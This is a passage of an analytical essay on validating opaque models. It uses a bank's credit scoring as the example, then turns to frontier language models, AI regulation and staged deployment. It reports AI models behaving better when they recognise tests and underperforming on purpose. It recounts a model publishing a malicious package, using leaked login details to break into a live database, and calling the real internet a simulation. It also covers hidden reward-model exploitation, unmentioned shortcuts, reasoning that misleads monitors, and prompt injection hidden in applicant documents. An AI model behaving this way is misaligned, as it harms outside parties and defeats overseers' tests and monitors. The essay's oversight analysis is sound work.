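In the second row, the bank would adopt a model that does more harm than good. Rudin sees the same problem in criminal justice, where a prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a score while the company that sold the score is unaffected. A regulator can make the bank count the full $150 million, for instance through liability. Even then, the total doesn't show that the bank's shareholders get the savings while a few thousand applicants may bear most of the harm. When people who never agreed to a risk could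 be severely harmed, a regulator has good reason to set a maximum acceptable chance of that harm, however large the savings are.

### Counting opacity once

A bank that scores models on complexity, novelty and materiality may already be counting opacity. A British bank, for example, does so if it treats poor explainability as complexity.

It helps to split the risk into two parts:

P(undetected fault) = P(fault) × P(validators miss it, given that it exists)

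Complexity and novelty mostly affect the chance that a fault exists. Opacity mostly affects the chance that validators miss it. Materiality enters later, as the cost of the fault. With invented figures that match the cost comparison, and a vendor's secret scorecard added, the three credit models might look like this:

| Model | Chance of a serious fault | Share that validators miss | Chance of an undetected fault |
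|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's scorecard | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Ensemble | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Vendor's secret scorecard | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |

Opacity is the only reason the bank would rate the vendor's scorecard differently from its own. But opacity accounts for little of the ensemble's extra risk. If validators could find faults in the ensemble as easily as in the bank's scorecard, the chance of an undetected fault would fall only from 3% to 2.5%.

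Counting opacity twice can reverse a decision. Suppose the bank's complexity score already reflects how hard complex models are to check, and so accounts for the whole rise from 1% to 3%. If the bank then adds two percentage points for opacity, it will use 5% instead of 3%. For a $50 million fault, this turns an expected gain of $0.5 million into an expected loss of $0.5 million, and the bank rejects a model it should have used.

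The bank should therefore score opacity separately only if its scores for complexity and novelty measure how likely faults are, not how hard they are to find. To replace some of the guesswork, its developers could plant 100 known faults in copies of each model and count how many the validators find with all their available tests and tools. If the validators find as many in the ensemble as in the scorecard, the bank has no reason to add anything for opacity, at least for faults like those planted.

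## What this means for deploying advanced AI

The bank had a readable credit model that did the same job as the opaque one, so it could plant faults in both and compare the results. It has no readable counterpart for a large language model, because no scorecard or small decision tree can answer a customer's letter, summarise a loan file and repair the bank's software. Rudin's proposed mandate bars an opaque model when a readable one performs as well, so it would never bar a general-purpose model altogether.

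The bank can still decide what to use the model for, how much the model may do without a person's approval, and whether to wait for better evidence. Each time it considers a new use, it should also check whether a transparent alternative exists. For example, it can produce payment reminders from a fixed template and make loan decisions with the scorecard. US regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models, so the bank will have to set most of its own conditions for using the model.

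### Why a test result covers less

A credit model gets the same fields for every applicant and returns a probability, so a good sample of past applications resembles most of the inputs it will receive. An assistant built on a language model gets whatever customers write, and its ability can vary sharply between tasks that look equally hard to a person.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had managed. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it focused on poorly chosen measures of success in an open-ended research task. An employer who saw a programmer solve the hardest problems would probably assume that the programmer could follow instructions. That assumption is unsafe for a language model,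 so the bank has to test separately for many abilities it would take for granted in a new employee.

A high average accuracy can hide frequent failures on one kind of task. Suppose the bank tests an assistant on 3,000 customer letters, 100 of each of 30 kinds, and 99% of the replies are correct. All 30 mistakes could be in replies about the accounts of customers who have died, which would mean the assistant got 30% of those replies wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for every kind of letter, the bank would need 2,995 replies of each kind without a mistake, or 89,850 in all. The assistant could write them quickly, but if a person needed five minutes to check each one, the checking would take about 7,500 hours, or four years of full-time work. By contrast, a computer could check the credit ensemble for wrong-way scores.

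Even 89,850 clean replies would cover only the 30 kinds of letter that someone thought of. Approval should therefore apply to a list of uses, and the bank should log what staff and customers actually ask for, as Konrad and colleagues' Verification Coverage also requires. If a tenth of requests are off the list, the bank has no test record for that part of the assistant's work.

### Tests that a model can recognise

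The scorecard and the ensemble give an application the same score whether or not someone is testing them. A language model can respond to anything in the text it receives, and test cases often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented company names or unusually tidy problems. If a model behaves better when those clues are present, it will do better in testing than in use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour mostly in situations that looked like tests.

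Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, it fails a randomly chosen test with probability (1 − a)/1,000. The table uses the clean-test formula to show how many clean tests are needed for 95% confidence that the real rate is below one in 1,000.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed |
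|---|---|
| None | 2,995 |
| 50% | 5,990 |
| 90% | 29,956 |
| 99% | 299,572 |
| All | No number is enough |

The bank also doesn't know which row it is in. It can count how often the model writes that it may be in a test, but a model can react to a clue without writing about it. Developers now treat this as a standard problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Such underperformance would make a test of dangerous abilities misleading too.

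A model can also mistake real use for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

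In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model generally called the internet a simulation.

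Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies labelled 79% of it as likely to have come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. The researchers also re-ran parts of the incident with added clues. At one point, signs that the internet was real increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it took the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of runs with or without those clues. An unambiguous message that the connection was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

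These experiments weaken a common excuse for bad test results, that the model knew nothing real was at stake. If a model can mistake the real internet for an exercise, its behavior in exercises is evidence of what it may do to real people. The experiments also make good results harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the situation artificially, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote beforehand, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the runs don't show how they would have behaved on the real internet.

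The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in a test where it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested. Either would produce a cleaner test record, but only better training would be a reason to expect safer behavior in use.

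A validator can reduce the risk that a system behaves differently under test by building tests from logs of real work, and by running the same case with and without clues that it is a test. If behaviour stays the same, the results deserve more weight. But the validator still has to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, and its pre-release tests gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. Some evidence will therefore have to come from real use, on a scale small enough that a failure does little harm.

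### What looking inside adds

If tests cannot settle how a model behaves, a validator may hope to find the answer inside it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tried this with a language model they had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it made no sense, because its training documents described reward models as favouring chocolate. Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what it had been trained to do.

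Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often label. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

This result is good evidence for giving validators more than chat access, but weaker evidence for examining the model's internals, because the successful teams could also read the data. The data described the reward models' supposed flaws in plain English, so a text search could turn up strong leads. A fault that arose by accident might leave no such description. Four teams and one planted fault are also too few to show how often audits succeed. Still, the result suggests that part of a language model's opacity comes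 from secrecy, which its owner can remove by granting access.

Finding a fact inside a model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 400 written medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard needing urgent attention. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated the hazardous cases from the others with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The researchers call this 53-percentage-point difference a gap between knowledge and action.

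Subtracting the 45.1% from the AUC is a little unfair, because an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at whatever threshold the model's answers imply. A more cautious prompt might catch more hazards but raise more false alarms. Even so, a hospital that inspected the model and found that it could distinguish emergencies would still have sent 79 of the 144 patients the wrong advice. Attempts to fix the answers by adjusting the model's internal activity mostly failed. The most successful method corrected 24% of the missed hazards but undid 6% of the correct detections.

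Developers use internal evidence mainly to question what a model writes or how it behaves in tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, published in September 2025, Anthropic addressed test recognition directly by suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising artificial scenarios, and the model misbehaved more often on some tests. In its 2026 study of the security incidents, Anthropic used one tool that turns internal activity into English paragraphs and another that measures how closely the activity matches particular words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements about the simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic warned that the paragraphs can be made up, and it trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than either tool.

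Like a SHAP chart, then, internal evidence can direct a validator to a test worth running, but it cannot yet replace the test.

### Written reasoning as partial transparency

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is the most readable evidence available about them, and it helped Anthropic reconstruct the security incidents step by step. But the text is also an output of the model, and reading all of it doesn't show a reviewer whether the written reasoning determined the action.

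Developers can also spoil this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A validator who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

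A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it first described three of the incidents and reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it regretted making such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

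Validators should therefore treat an admission in the reasoning as strong evidence of a problem, and its absence as much weaker evidence of safety. They can also test whether the reasoning matters by editing it and checking whether the action changes. They should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or punished the reasoning, because that affects how reliable it is.

### Low risk because ability is limited

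A company that can't show that its model will always behave well may still be able to show that the model could not do much damage. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic makes both kinds of argument. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment (a model pursuing something its developers did not intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

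Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version of the report made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and used only that internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

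An argument from limited ability is perfectly good while the limits hold. The difficulty is that ability grows, and a simplified calculation with invented figures shows what happens then:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(acts harmfully, given able) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

| | Able | Acts harmfully | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
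| A more capable model | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |

The risk rises fiftyfold even though the developer's alignment training and safeguards are as good as before. To bring it back to 0.05%, the developer would have to lower the product of the other two probabilities from 5% to 0.1%, and prove that it had done so. Reviewers found the evidence for those two probabilities inadequate. The table's assumption that they stay fixed is also optimistic, because a more capable model may be better at getting around safeguards or recognising tests.

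METR's successive reviews suggest that this erosion has begun. In October 2025, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk, partly because their abilities were limited (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In June 2026, METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities using its 38 hard tasks, although it thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR still found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

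Outsiders have trouble checking even these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The motive is reasonable, and METR had at least seen the evidence. But the public has to trust METR's reading of it, and METR was quite uncertain how to interpret much of it.

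Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing claims about whether an AI system might undermine human control. The field has no settled way to measure this, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to game it. A bank's validator can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but an auditor has no equivalent record for loss of control, and waiting for one would mean risking the harm the audit is meant to prevent. This favours publishing the evidence so that more people can work out what a good standard would measure.

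### What the law asks of frontier models

The European Union has the most detailed requirements in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those who follow its safety and security chapter assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report to the European Commission before release. In most cases they also need independent outside evaluators.

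California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments when they release a model. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. After the Mythos 5 incidents, tests look harder to distinguish from real use than the legislators may have expected. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

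*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and developer liability for unintended actions that harm others | Government evaluators inside the companies |
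| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

None of these laws and bills appears to make opacity itself a trigger. They select models by computing power, how advanced they are, or the size of the developer. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes one example, the original version of the FRONTIER Act. This approach seems right because every large language model is opaque, so a trigger based on opacity would treat a small model that suggests email replies the same as one that can break into a company's network.

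Opacity matters more once a model is covered, because it determines what evidence a developer can offer. The EU code mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Both powers would help when nobody can verify a model by examining its internal workings. A slower pace would give evaluators time to develop tests while developers can still argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The White House has moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, though those auditors will still need a standard to audit against.

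### From drafting letters to approving loans

A bank can control what a frontier model does there, even if it can't determine whether the model might cause a catastrophe. If it wants to use a language model for customer letters at first and perhaps for loans later, it could expand the model's role in six steps and require evidence before each one.

| Step | What the assistant may do | Evidence the bank needs first |
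|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft letters for a clerk to edit and send | Tests on old letters, and a count of how many planted errors clerks catch |
| 2 | Send routine letters itself | Enough clean drafts from step 1, for each kind of letter |
| 3 | Summarise loan applications for an officer | Comparison with summaries by people, and tests with misleading documents |
| 4 | Recommend a decision to the officer | Better predictions than the scorecard on recent loans |
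| 5 | Approve loans under $5,000, up to $5 million in total | The record from step 4, limits built into the payment system and a tested stop control |
| 6 | Approve and refuse loans unaided | Repayment records from step 5, accurate reasons for refusals and fair results between groups |

Step 1 needs little evidence because a clerk reads every letter before it goes out. It also produces evidence for step 2, since each edit marks a mistake. Suppose the planted errors show that clerks catch 60% of serious mistakes. If one letter in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, clerks will catch only 0.6 per 1,000 letters. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the bank therefore needs 4,992 drafts of each kind with no serious mistake found, rather than the 2,995 it would need if clerks caught every one. Collecting that many may take a week for payment reminders but years for letters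 to bereaved families, which the bank can leave with the clerks.

From step 3 onwards, the assistant reads documents from loan applicants. An applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip, in white text on a white page, to describe the income as verified. An average failure rate is a poor guide to this risk. If one wording in 1,000 works, a fraudster can search for it and share it, and the failure rate among fraudulent applications may soon approach 100%. The bank should pay testers to look for such wordings, and it should check important figures against a source that the applicant can't edit. The scorecard would need only the second safeguard, because nobody can give it instructions.

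Step 4 does have a transparent comparator, because the scorecard already predicts defaults. The bank should compare the scorecard's predictions with the language model's on loans made after the model's training data ends. Recent training text describes the crash of 2008, so good predictions about loans from 2007 might partly reflect hindsight. The bank should also submit each application several times with harmless changes of wording. If a recommendation changes when the applicant writes "I rent my flat" instead of "I am a tenant", the assistant has a fault that the scorecard cannot have.

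Software that the assistant can't override should enforce the limits on its authority, because instructions alone can lose their effect as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the exercise's scope stopped the model's harmful behaviour 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. An instruction to approve nothing above $5,000 might weaken in the same way during a long session, so the payment system itself should reject larger sums, whatever the assistant writes.

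The bank may never need step 6. If the assistant predicts defaults no better than the scorecard, the bank can use it to extract income and debts from the applicant's documents, have the applicant confirm the figures, and leave the decision to the scorecard. The opaque model then does the part for which there is no transparent alternative. A declined applicant gets reasons based on a formula that anyone at the bank can check. Errors in the extracted figures could still cause someone to be declined, but the bank can correct them.

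If the assistant is much better than the scorecard, step 6 becomes a serious option, but it needs the strongest evidence because no person sees the refusals. The bank should keep sending a random sample of refused applications to officers who haven't seen the assistant's decision, and lend to some of those applicants anyway, as it would to check the ensemble.

### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection is that this takes too long. If each step lasts six months, the bank reaches step 6 after two and a half years, by which time the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times. Meanwhile, customers wait days for decisions they could have had in minutes. In medicine, a similar delay could lead to deaths.

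The delay is smaller than it looks because the bank gets much of the benefit in the early steps, where the requirements are light. When the vendor replaces the model, the bank can compare the two versions on stored cases and start again only where they differ. For loans, missed payments in the first three months give a warning long before the two-year default figures arrive.

Some of the delay remains, and the bank should count its cost. Suppose unaided approvals would save $1 million a year, and a serious fault would cost $150 million. Waiting two years costs $2 million in lost savings, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that fault by more than about 1.3 percentage points. For a use where the worst fault would cost $5 million, the wait would have to lower the chance by more than 40 points. It almost certainly wouldn't, so the bank should go ahead sooner.

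A longer wait before a frontier developer deploys a system may be justified when a failure could permanently harm outsiders, even if the wait postpones benefits such as new medicines. But the delay needs an end point. A regulator could ask for a failure rate below one in 10,000 on an agreed set of tasks, or for outside auditors to find nine of ten planted faults. A regulator who asks only for the model to be "understood" gives the developer no clear target, and may keep a useful system out of service indefinitely without knowing what would change the decision.
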